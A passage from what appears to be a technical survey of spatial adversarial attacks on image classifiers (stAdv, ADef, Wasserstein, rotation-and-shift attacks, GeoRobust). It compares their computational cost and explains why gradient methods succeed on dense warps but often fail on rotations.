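Suppose the loss rises by 5 per unit of brightness at pixel 1 and by only 0.2 at pixel 2. A pixel attack would change both and gain most from pixel 1. The warp's gradient is 5 × 0 = 0 at pixel 1 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 at pixel 2, so the warp starts at pixel 2, where the picture has an edge, even though the model is 25 times more sensitive to brightness at pixel 1. Xiao and colleagues plotted flows that show this pattern. On handwritten digits, the flows cluster along the strokes' outlines, and in a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement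 fell on the bike.

Flat areas also slow the smoothing. Inside a perfectly flat area, the only gradient comes from the penalty, which links each pixel to its immediate neighbours. If the search starts from an unwarped image, movement that begins at an edge can spread into the flat area by at most one pixel per iteration, so it needs at least 25 iterations to reach the centre of an area 50 pixels wide. Real photographs are rarely perfectly flat, so the limit is less strict in practice, but a plain wall or an evenly lit cheek comes close. The Gaussian filter that Alaifari and colleagues use spreads movement over several pixels at once.

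The weak gradient alone can't account for hundreds of evaluations. Alaifari and colleagues use the same gradient, and their attack needed only about four iterations on Inception v3, with displacements mostly short enough for the gradient to be reliable. An attack that had to move content by several pixels would need more steps. But their result suggests that the gradient's short range seriously slows an attack only when it also has to find the smoothest possible warp.

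### Looking for the smallest distortion

stAdv tries to keep the distortion low as well as cause an error. That aim needn't make an attack slow, since DeepFool also looks for a small change and was the fastest attack in the timings from *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) provide a better comparison in *DeepFool*, because they timed three pixel attacks on the same networks and the same laptop, without a graphics card. The attacks were FGSM, their own DeepFool, and the L-BFGS attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of penalised problems.

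| Network | Pixel values per image | FGSM | DeepFool | Penalised L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 784 | 20 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 784 | 10 ms | 50 ms | over 2 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 180 ms | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50 ms | 220 ms | over 7 s |

The L-BFGS attack took at least 140 times as long as FGSM on every network, and more than 270 times as long on one. These ratios are close to the 216-fold gap between stAdv and the fast landmark attack, although this experiment involved no warping. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the slowness of L-BFGS had also made adversarial training impractical, and they presented FGSM partly as a remedy.

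DeepFool was also looking for the smallest change, but took only four to six times as long as FGSM. Each of its steps has an exact answer. For a model that chooses between two labels according to the sign of a score s(x), the smallest change that reaches the straight-line estimate of the boundary is:

r = − s(x) · ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖²

DeepFool takes this step, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the label changes, usually within three iterations. Its changes were three and a half to five times smaller than FGSM's, and the L-BFGS attack's changes were 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's. In this experiment, searching for a small change multiplied the running time by about five. Solving penalised problems with L-BFGS, instead of taking exact steps, multiplied it by at least another 30.

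The further factor can't simply carry over to stAdv, which solves one penalised problem when τ is fixed rather than a series. But stAdv's best solution usually lies where the chosen label's score only just equals its rival's. L_adv pulls the flow towards a stronger warp until the scores are equal, then stays at zero beyond that point, where only the penalty acts and pulls the flow back. This creates a corner in the objective, so near the end of the search, a solver that relies on smooth curvature has to settle on the solution through small steps and rejected trials.

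### Are there too many variables?

Dabouei and colleagues gave the usual explanation when they introduced their landmark attack, writing that optimising a flow for every pixel "produces a highly non-convex cost function". They called the computationally demanding L-BFGS optimisation the method's critical limitation. A non-convex function can have many valleys, so a search that only goes downhill may stop in a poor one. The explanation combines three claims, about the number of variables, the shape of the loss and the solver, and the evidence for them differs.

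The number of variables is the weakest of these explanations. A colour pixel attack has 50% more variables than a flow field on the same image, yet FGSM needs only one gradient evaluation. By contrast, the L-BFGS attack took more than two seconds to choose only 784 pixel values in timings by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The deformation attack by Alaifari and colleagues has as many variables as stAdv because it also uses a full flow field, but it finishes in a few iterations. For an attacker who has gradients, extra variables matter mainly when they depend on each other, as they do under stAdv's penalty.

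Pixel attacks also face a non-convex loss, because they go through the same network, but warping makes the non-convexity worse. Adding to a pixel's value changes the image linearly, while moving a pixel brings in whatever brightness the picture has at the new position. In a striped shirt, for instance, that brightness rises and falls repeatedly as the displacement grows, and each stripe can create a separate local minimum in the loss. This hardly arises for displacements of less than a pixel, and the successful deformations on ImageNet photographs were mostly that small.

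The claim about L-BFGS has the most support, though the solver's effect is hard to separate from that of the penalty that led to its use. The landmark attack that Dabouei and colleagues compared with stAdv replaced L-BFGS with steps based on the sign of the gradient. It also reduced the variables to 136 and penalised the length of each movement rather than the difference between neighbours. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell which contributed most to the 216-fold gain. Separating them would require running stAdv's objective with a simpler solver, running L-BFGS on a flow field without the penalty, and counting gradient evaluations until the first error in each case.

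### A second case: moving brightness between pixels

Wasserstein attacks also allow an image to change by moving its content, and they were slow for a related reason. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat brightness as a mass that an attacker can carry from one pixel to another. The Wasserstein distance between an image x and an altered image z is the least work needed to turn one into the other:

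W(x, z) = min_Π Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The mass leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the mass arriving must add up to its value in z. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel. As with a flow field, a one-pixel shift is a small change, although this attack doesn't bend the picture.

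Wong and colleagues used PGD, which includes a projection step that finds the nearest permitted image. This step is trivial for a pixel budget, but for a Wasserstein budget it is a separate optimisation problem with one variable for every pair of pixel values. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values and therefore about 22.7 billion pairs. The slow part of the attack happens outside the network, so counting gradient evaluations would not include it.

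Two shortcuts made the attack practical. Wong and colleagues allowed brightness to move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, and they approximated the projection with a modified Sinkhorn iteration, a fast method that repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table. On CIFAR-10, each projection took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images, or 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. An attack that used all 400 permitted steps would need four to five minutes per batch for projection alone, or about three seconds per image. The attack reduced a standard model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a budget of 0.1.

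The approximate projection weakened the attack. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested it on two random sets of 400 numbers that were 0.797 apart, with a budget of 0.5. An exact projection should end at a distance of 0.5, but the approximate one ended between 0.267 and 0.437, and the more accurate settings needed more iterations, up to 205. Each projection pulled the image too far back towards the original, so an attack with small steps made almost no progress.

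Wu and colleagues found a way to compute the projection exactly. They added a penalty for moving brightness, weighted by λ. Once λ is fixed, the best plan for each pixel's brightness no longer depends on the plans for the others, so the algorithm only has to find the value of λ that uses up the budget. It does this by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, usually in 15 rounds. At a budget of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the approximate projection needed 79 rounds and left the model with 65.6% accuracy, even after Wu and colleagues had tuned it. The exact projection reduced accuracy to 3.4% at the same budget, while the original attack had reached 3% with a budget 20 times as large. Each round was also five to seven times faster, which makes a whole projection roughly 26 to 37 times faster.

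They also tried the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids projection. At each step it solves a linear approximation of the problem within the budget, much as FGSM does for pixel values, then moves part of the way towards that solution. Each round was two to three times faster again, and accuracy fell to 3.7%, nearly as low as with exact projection.

A flow field for a 224 × 224 photograph has 100,352 variables, while a transport plan needs up to 3.8 million, even with movement restricted to 5 × 5 squares. The transport problem is still manageable because a single Lagrange multiplier splits it into independent parts. stAdv's penalty on the flow field links every pixel to its neighbours separately, and no single multiplier removes all of those links.

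## Why do gradients often fail on rotations and shifts?

Gradient methods do badly at choosing how to rotate and shift a whole image, often worse than a few random guesses. The loss has many low peaks and flat areas where gradient steps get stuck, even though the problem has only three variables and no smoothness penalty, and so looks much easier than stAdv's. Attackers do better by searching the range of possible transformations.

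### Gradients, random tries and a grid

The main evidence comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their attack turns the image around its centre by an angle θ, then shifts it by δu pixels sideways and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's size, which meant 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Within those limits, they compared three ways of choosing the transformation:

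- The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the allowed range. That should be enough to cross the whole range, so the attack is unlikely to run out of steps.
- Best-of-10 random search tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- Grid search tries every combination of five sideways shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations.

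The table shows the accuracy that standard models kept under each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Model passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 1 forward | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 200 forward, 200 backward | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Best of 10 random tries | 10 forward | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
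| Grid of 775 | 775 forward | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on all three data sets with one-fortieth of the passes. The grid search was far stronger than both, and it needed less than twice as many passes as the gradient attack. Elapsed time should favour the two searches more than pass counts do, because a graphics card can process many transformations in one batch, while gradient steps must run one after another. Neither search needs gradients, so a black-box attacker can use both.

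The gradient attack starts from a random transformation, so comparing it with a single random try shows how much its 200 steps added. The steps made a clear difference on MNIST, almost none on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues also attacked an ImageNet model they had trained on randomly rotated and shifted photographs. Under the gradient attack, the model's accuracy was 66.05%, slightly higher than its 65.96% on unaltered photographs.

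This comparison slightly favors the random search, which had ten tries while the gradient attack had one random start. Restarting the gradient attack would make it stronger, but each restart takes as many passes as 400 random tries.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports the same weakness. On one CIFAR-10 model, a gradient attack reduced accuracy only from 92.19% to 88.84%, while a grid search reduced it to 64.26%. But that model had been trained against the same kind of gradient attack, which may have made the attack look weaker than it would on other models.

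Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, a grid of rotations alone left 24.71% accuracy, compared with 66.17% for a grid of shifts alone. Part of this loss could have come from content leaving the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on new models trained on images with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. The grid still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

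### Why ten tries can be enough

If a share p of the allowed transformations fools the model on a given image, the chance that at least one of k random tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 20% of transformations work, ten random tries have an 89% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 10% if only 1% work. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of fooling transformations on the grid, but for a significant fraction of images, 20% or more of the grid worked.

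The CIFAR-10 results fit this pattern. Accuracy was 60.93% after one random transformation per image. If every image had been equally vulnerable, ten tries would have cut it to 0.6093¹⁰, or about 0.7%, but it was actually 20.13%. Ten tries therefore caught the easy images but missed many of those that only a few transformations would cause the model to misclassify, and the grid found most of the rest.

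### Why gradient steps get stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images as they rotated and shifted them, and found many local peaks, most of them low. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if the model still gives the correct answer. MNIST images had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction. On ImageNet, the angles that fool a model often form separate groups, so a model can misclassify a photograph at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again.

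Gradients often fail on rotations partly because even a small rotation can move pixels near the edge of the image too far for the gradient to be reliable. In a 299 × 299 image, a pixel at the middle of an edge is about 149 pixels from the centre. Turning the image by one degree moves that pixel 2.6 pixels, and turning it by 30 degrees moves it about 77. The gradient from bilinear sampling is reliable for only about one pixel of movement, which near the edge is about 0.4 degrees of rotation, out of an allowed range of 60 degrees.

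A rotation also moves every pixel at once, and the effects can cancel out. The slope of the loss with respect to the angle is a sum over all pixels:

dL/dθ = Σ_p (∂L/∂x_p) · (dx_p/dθ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angle is a sum over pixels. Each term multiplies the loss's sensitivity to a pixel's brightness by the rate at which that brightness changes as the image turns. If four pixels contribute 3, −2, −2 and 1, the sum is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which way to turn the image, even though the model is sensitive to all four pixels. Gradients still work for dense flows partly because a dense flow can move each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss.

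With only three variables, an attack also has few ways off a low peak. A rotation attack gets stuck wherever no small change to one angle and two distances raises the loss, while a pixel attack gets stuck only where no small change to any of the image's many pixel values does. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few variables. This explanation would also fit the consistent results Mądry and colleagues got from PGD on pixels.

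The problem is less severe on some models. On a CIFAR-10 model that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against pixel attacks, accuracy was 58.33% after one random transformation and 33.24% after the gradient attack, so the gradient steps helped. Ten random tries still lowered accuracy further, to 19.38%. Training against pixel attacks may have made the loss smoother, although the experiment didn't test this.

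Searches that don't use gradients can also fail if they stay close to their best result so far. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) tested an evolution strategy, which makes a random change to the best transformation found so far and keeps the change if the model does worse. On a standard MNIST model, accuracy was 37.61% after 10 tries and 37.87% after 100. Ten tries spread evenly over the whole range lowered accuracy to 27.19%, and the grid search lowered it to zero. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most damaging transformations usually lie near the limits of the range, which a search centred on the unaltered image seldom reaches.

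### ManiFool, a gradient method that did better

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, had more success with gradients. Their method, ManiFool, starts from the unaltered image and looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label. At each step, it computes the ordinary pixel gradient and finds the combination of rotation, shift and other variables that comes closest to following it:

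u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f

Here f is the correct label's score minus a rival's, and each column of J describes how the image changes as one variable increases. ManiFool then picks the step length that reduces f the most. It also adds part of the previous step, which Kanbak and colleagues found made the search less likely to get stuck. It repeats the search for several rival labels and keeps the smallest transformation.

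They compared it with Manitest, an older method that searches outwards through a grid of transformations until the label changes. The test used 1,000 MNIST images and ran without a graphics card.

| Transformation | Variables | ManiFool, seconds per image | Manitest, seconds per image | Extra size of ManiFool's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9% |
| Rotation and shift | 3 | 3.6 | 23.9 | 5% |
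| Scaling and shift | 3 | 6.2 | 34.6 | 7% |
| Rotation, scaling and shift | 4 | 3.1 | 29.5 | 1% |

With three or four variables, ManiFool was five to ten times faster, and its transformations were only slightly larger than the smallest on the grid. It probably helps that ManiFool looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, which may be close enough for the gradient to still be reliable. The most damaging transformation within 30 degrees, by contrast, can be anywhere in that range.

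Engstrom and colleagues object that the many poor peaks make it unclear how close ManiFool comes to the smallest transformation that fools the network. They also find its measure of size, the length of a path through the set of transformed images, harder to interpret than degrees and pixels. The comparison with Manitest partly answers the first objection, but only for MNIST, where poor peaks are less common. Kanbak and colleagues ran only ManiFool on ImageNet because Manitest was too slow, so we don't know how much larger than necessary ManiFool's transformations were there.

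### How GeoRobust divides the range

A grid can miss errors that lie between its points. Yang and colleagues tested this by increasing the grid from 775 transformations to 7,500, which lowered accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points across nine combinations of data set and training method. The smaller grid was therefore close to the worst case, at least for these models, which they had trained to resist rotations and shifts.

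*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) closes the gaps completely. Because a digital image has a finite number of pixels, only certain values of a variable produce a new output image, and testing those values covers every possible result. For shifts, there is one value for each pixel position, or 89,401 for a 299 × 299 image.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, try to find the worst case with fewer queries. Their tool, GeoRobust, divides the range of transformations into boxes and tests the centre of each. It looks for the lowest margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the input.

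Suppose the only variable is rotation, from −30 to 30 degrees, and the margin at 0 degrees is 4. GeoRobust splits the range into three boxes and tests the centres of the two outer ones, at −20 and 20 degrees. If the margins there are 3 and 1, it next divides the box around 20 degrees into three and tests 13.3 and 26.7 degrees. If the margins there are 2 and −0.5, it has found an error at 26.7 degrees.

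To find the worst case, it then has to decide which boxes to divide next. If the margin can change by at most K per degree, a box with centre c and half-width σ can't contain a margin lower than:

ℓ(c) − K · σ

If K were known, GeoRobust could permanently discard any box whose limit was above the lowest margin found so far. But calculating K exactly for a large network is impractical, so GeoRobust divides a box if some positive K would make it the most promising. In the example, the narrow box around 26.7 degrees qualifies for small values of K, and the wide box around −20 degrees qualifies if K is above about 0.53, because a margin that changes so quickly could fall further inside a wide box. The box around 0 degrees is equally wide but has a higher margin at its centre, so no K makes it the most promising. GeoRobust divides it later, which is why the search converges on the worst case if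 it runs long enough.

GeoRobust also divides some of the next-best boxes in each round, because a graphics card can test several transformations in almost the same time as one. Wang and colleagues compared its speed with that of random and grid searches on ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% scaling.

| Transformation | Variables | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
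|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 667 queries, 2.4 s | 2,000 queries, 4.8 s | 2,000 queries, 4.7 s |
| Shift | 2 | 1,046 queries, 3.6 s | 4,000 queries, 9.4 s | 5,000 queries, 11.9 s |
| Rotation and shift | 3 | 1,187 queries, 4.1 s | 6,000 queries, 14.4 s | 10,000 queries, 29.3 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shift | 4 | 1,295 queries, 4.5 s | 8,000 queries, 19.1 s | 100,000 queries, 251.3 s |

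With four variables, GeoRobust was 56 times faster than the grid, and both reduced the model's accuracy from 74% on unaltered images to 46%. Random search reduced it to 49% with 8% of the grid's queries.

The accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, though. The random and grid searches count actual errors, while GeoRobust counts an image as safe only if it estimates that the lowest possible margin is above zero. It bases that estimate on the steepest slope it has found so far, and the true K may be higher. In a wider benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ResNet50 kept 54.00% accuracy against the transformations that GeoRobust found, but GeoRobust counted only 31.12% of images as safe.

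### A test on aircraft landing

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) compares gradients and GeoRobust on a system that estimates an aircraft's position as it approaches a runway. A neural network finds the runway's four corners in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. The attacks rotate the image and change its contrast to maximise the position error. The paper treats an error above 1,000 metres as a safety failure.

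The comparison used 100 images and gave each attack between 0.1 and 5 seconds per image. The gradient attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, APGD's median error levelled off near 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within 2 seconds. In a separate test on 1,000 images, the median error without any attack was about 200 metres. When the attacks could only rotate the image, APGD did no better than random search, and adding contrast put it further behind.

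Theau and Ducoffe attribute APGD's poor results to the shape of the loss, but the solver used in the test may also have contributed. The usual solver doesn't provide gradients, so APGD had to use a substitute. Given the network's predicted corners, the two solvers had similar median errors, at 201 and 238 metres, but the substitute's results varied much more when the predictions were badly wrong.

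The scoring may also have favoured GeoRobust. Theau and Ducoffe assign an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to find the runway. The gradient doesn't reflect such a jump beforehand, but a search that samples the whole range can land on it. Theau and Ducoffe don't report how many of GeoRobust's large errors were missed runways. GeoRobust's guarantee of finding the worst case doesn't cover these jumps. They also left out shifts, because shifts can make the system switch abruptly from one detected runway to another.

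### What happens with more variables

Grids quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten values per variable, a grid has 1,000 points for three variables, a million for the six of an affine warp, and 10¹⁸ for the 18 in the radar attack by Zhang and colleagues. The four-variable grid search by Wang and colleagues ran about 400 queries per second. At that speed, a million points would take about 42 minutes per image, and 10¹⁸ would take about 80 million years.

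Dividing the range into boxes delays this problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n variables, the gap between the lowest margin found and the true minimum is less than:

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

Halving this limit takes about 8 times as many rounds with three variables, 64 times as many with six, and 262,144 times as many with 18. GeoRobust's time rose only from 2.4 seconds with one variable to 4.5 seconds with four, but it had a cap of 150 rounds and 2,000 queries per image. Those times therefore don't show how long it would need to keep the same precision as variables are added.

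Random search works better when a larger share of transformations fool the model, so adding variables can make it more effective. When Barbany Mayor added scaling and skewing to rotation and shift, for six variables, ten random tries reduced a standard MNIST model's accuracy to 0.16%. A model trained on the worst of ten random transformations kept 75.91% accuracy after ten tries but only 39.58% after a hundred, so a tester who stopped at ten would have greatly overestimated its robustness. The 39.58% figure is still only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy, and checking it with a fine enough six-variable grid would take a great deal of computation.

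## What has made whole-image warps cheaper to compute?

Researchers have made dense warps faster to compute in two ways. The first is to set up the attack so that each step can be solved exactly, as in a pixel attack. An image then needs about 4 to 20 gradient evaluations, instead of the hundreds that stAdv probably used. The second is to do the work in advance, by training a network that outputs warps or by finding a single warp that fools a model on most images. The first approach is fast enough that the second saves time only for someone who attacks a very large number of images.

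### How ADef finds a small warp

ADef, the deformation attack by Alaifari and colleagues, applies DeepFool's method to a flow field. Let f(x) be a rival label's score minus the correct label's score. It is negative while the model is right, and the attack has to raise it to zero. For a small flow τ, the straight-line estimate is:

f(x warped by τ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_p D_p · τ_p

D_p is the gradient for the displacement of pixel p. Setting the estimate to zero gives a single equation, with 178,802 unknowns for a 299 × 299 image, so infinitely many flows satisfy it. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements, known as the least-squares solution:

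τ_p = − f(x) · D_p / Σ_q |D_q|²

Each pixel moves along its own gradient, and pixels with larger gradients move further. Suppose the rival label is 2 logits behind and only two pixels have nonzero gradients, (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their squared lengths add up to 25, so ADef multiplies each gradient by 2/25. The displacements are (0.24, 0) and (0, 0.32), which should raise the rival's relative score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2 logits.

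This flow can be rough, so ADef smooths it with a Gaussian filter S. Blurring a flow usually changes how far it moves the score, but ADef corrects for this by rescaling:

τ = − f(x) · S(S(D)) / Σ_q |S(D)_q|²

The filter spreads movement from pixel p to pixel q as strongly as from q to p, so the smoothed flow still closes the whole estimated gap. The smoothing takes only two blurs.

ADef then warps the image, computes a new gradient and repeats until the label changes. If it stalls on the boundary between two labels, it enlarges the total flow by 10% on ImageNet and 20% on MNIST.

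Using a filter with a standard deviation of one pixel, ADef fooled Inception v3 on 98.94% of the ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, after an average of 4.05 iterations. For the ResNet-101 network, the figures were 99.78% and 4.18 iterations. Alaifari and colleagues report iterations, not seconds. If each iteration took 45 milliseconds, as in the landmark attack that Dabouei and colleagues timed, four would take about 0.2 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for stAdv on the machine used for that timing.

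ADef needed only about 4 gradients per image on ImageNet, partly because it targeted a single wrong label, the one with the second-highest probability. Trying all 999 wrong labels to find the smallest flow would raise the total to about 4,000 gradients per image.

An attacker who wants a particular label may also need a much larger warp. Alaifari and colleagues changed a model's label for a handwritten 9 to 4 with a maximum displacement of 0.57 pixels, but changing it to 1 took 2.53 pixels. They don't give iteration counts for chosen labels. Comparing ADef's four iterations with stAdv favours ADef, because stAdv aims for a chosen label.

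The second setting is the light smoothing. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception v3 experiment with other filters, keeping their three-pixel limit on movement.

| Filter's standard deviation, pixels | Success | Average largest displacement, pixels | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 4.4 |
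| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 5.5 |

Heavier smoothing barely changed the number of iterations successful attacks needed, but it cut the success rate by almost a third. Some of the failures may only reflect the three-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues note may be too strict for very smooth flows because they can move content further before the picture looks wrong.

### How a displacement limit copies PGD

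Zhang and Wang made the flow problem look even more like a pixel attack. With the length of each displacement limited to a budget ε, the flow that raises the straight-line estimate of the loss the most moves every pixel the full distance along its own gradient g_p:

ω_p = ε · g_p / |g_p|

In the two-pixel example, both pixels would move 0.286 of a pixel, which would close the 2-logit gap because 3 × 0.286 + 4 × 0.286 ≈ 2. The largest displacement is smaller than ADef's 0.32 because ADef minimises the sum of squared displacements, which moves the pixels that affect the gap most the furthest.

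The formula applies FGSM's rule to arrows. FGSM reduces each number to its sign, which is the same as dividing the number by its size. Dividing an arrow by its length similarly leaves only its direction. Taking the sign of each component separately would distort that direction. For example, a gradient of (3, 0.1) points almost straight along the first axis, but its signs, (1, 1), point diagonally.

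The full attack starts from a random flow within the budget and repeats a short step:

ω_p ← Π( ω_p + α · g_p / |g_p| )

The projection Π shortens any displacement longer than ε to length ε. With a step size α of 0.15 and a gradient of (3, 4), a pixel with no initial displacement moves by (0.09, 0.12). A second step in the same direction takes it to (0.18, 0.24), a displacement of 0.3 pixels. If ε is 0.3, a third step takes it to (0.27, 0.36), and the projection returns it to (0.18, 0.24). As in a pixel attack, the projection handles each pixel separately and needs no search.

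Each step applies the total flow to the original image. Zhang and Wang advise against warping an already warped image because each round of bilinear sampling adds blur.

They tested the attack on standard models with a budget of 0.3 pixels and compared it with pixel attacks that had a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels.

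| Attack | Gradient evaluations | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.6% | 79.0% | 97.2% |
| FGSM | 1 | 36.9% | 10.0% | 53.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Warp | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

With the same number of gradient evaluations, the warp was as strong as PGD on two data sets and slightly weaker on the third. This shows that a dense warp doesn't inherently need hundreds of evaluations. The table can't be used to tell which kind of attack is stronger, because the pixel and displacement budgets aren't equivalent. Since bilinear sampling adds little time to each pass, the two attacks should also take about the same time to run.

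This attack does not guarantee a smooth warp. Two neighbouring pixels can each move 0.3 pixels in opposite directions, so that they sample points 0.6 pixels further apart or closer together. That distortion is small, but Zhang and Wang observed that images looked less like the originals as the budget approached one pixel.

Their rule of thumb limited displacements to 1% of the image's width, and they used it only on images of 32 × 32 pixels. On a 299 × 299 photograph, the same rule would let pixels move by up to 3 pixels and neighbours' displacements differ by up to 6, which could scramble fine detail.

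Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, found a simple way to restore smoothness on larger images. Their Elastic attack optimises a hidden flow W with a fixed limit on each displacement, then blurs W with a Gaussian filter to get the flow that warps the image. A blur is a weighted average, so the blurred displacements also stay within the limit. Because the limit applies to each hidden displacement separately, the attacker can still solve each step exactly.

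For 224 × 224 images, Kang and colleagues used a filter with a standard deviation of about three pixels. They ran Elastic and seven other attacks against 48 models trained on 100 of ImageNet's labels, so Elastic was practical on a large scale.

Elastic can't produce very fine warps, because its blur cancels out opposite movements in neighbouring pixels. ADef's results with wider filters suggest that this limit would lower the success rate at a small budget. Kang and colleagues used a range of budgets and accepted visible distortion at the upper end, because they wanted to test models and didn't need every attack to go unnoticed.

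Another option is to keep an ordinary optimisation but change the solver. Liu and colleagues optimise their flow with AdamW, a first-order method widely used to train neural networks. AdamW takes one step per gradient evaluation, so it avoids the rejected trial steps of L-BFGS.

### Why gradients work on dense flows but fail on rotations

Zhang and Wang contrast their success with an earlier gradient attack on rotations and shifts by Engstrom and colleagues, which did worse than ten random tries. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in how far pixels could move and how many variables the attacker controlled.

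On a 32 × 32 image, Zhang and Wang's flow attack had 2,048 variables and could move each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues' attack had only three variables, but its largest rotation moves a pixel at the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels, before any shift. Since the gradient is a useful guide only for movements of up to about one pixel, it covers the flow attack's whole range but only a small part of the rotation range.

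Engstrom and colleagues could check their gradient attack against a grid search, but Zhang and Wang had no similar check because a grid search is impossible with 2,048 variables. This hardly matters for the standard CIFAR-10 model, where their attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. On a model trained against pixel attacks, the attack left 45.6% accuracy, and a better search might have found more errors.

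Experiments support only part of this explanation. The short reach of the gradient follows from the sampling formula, and Engstrom and colleagues plotted the low peaks in the loss for a few rotated images. The idea that thousands of extra variables help an attack escape those peaks is still a conjecture.

The most direct evidence for the conjecture comes from *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), in which Sun, Li and Lin combined a dense flow with a six-variable affine warp and optimised both at once with PGD. The loss surface they plotted on CIFAR-10 looked smooth and regular, and they concluded that the combination had largely removed the problem that Engstrom and colleagues found.

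The plot is limited evidence for that conclusion because it shows only a two-dimensional slice through a space of more than 2,000 variables, and a smooth slice can miss peaks elsewhere. That space still includes every rotation the affine part allows, with the flow set to zero. The extra variables may offer a way off a low peak, but the plot doesn't test whether an attack uses it. Sun and colleagues also didn't change the number of variables while keeping the allowed movement constant.

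Their accuracy figures are more informative. Gradient attacks on the flow alone left a standard CIFAR-10 model with 9.34% accuracy, averaged over several attack strengths, while gradient attacks on the affine warp alone left it with 57.28%. The budgets weren't matched, but gradient attacks again did more damage through the flow, this time within a single set of experiments. Training the model against pixel attacks raised its accuracy under the flow attack to 72.29% but lowered it under the affine attack to 18.94%. A dense warp that moves pixels only a short distance therefore seems to exploit much the same weaknesses as a pixel attack, which would help explain why PGD works well on both.

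How far the pixels move probably matters more than the number of variables. ManiFool, which searches for the nearest error, did well on MNIST with gradients and only two to four variables, so having few variables doesn't always defeat a gradient attack. A direct test would limit rotations to about one degree, which keeps CIFAR-10 pixels within roughly 0.4 pixels of where they started. If gradients then worked, distance would be the main cause. A second test could let a dense flow move pixels by the full 8 pixels and see whether its gradients began to fail.

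### Training a network to produce the warp

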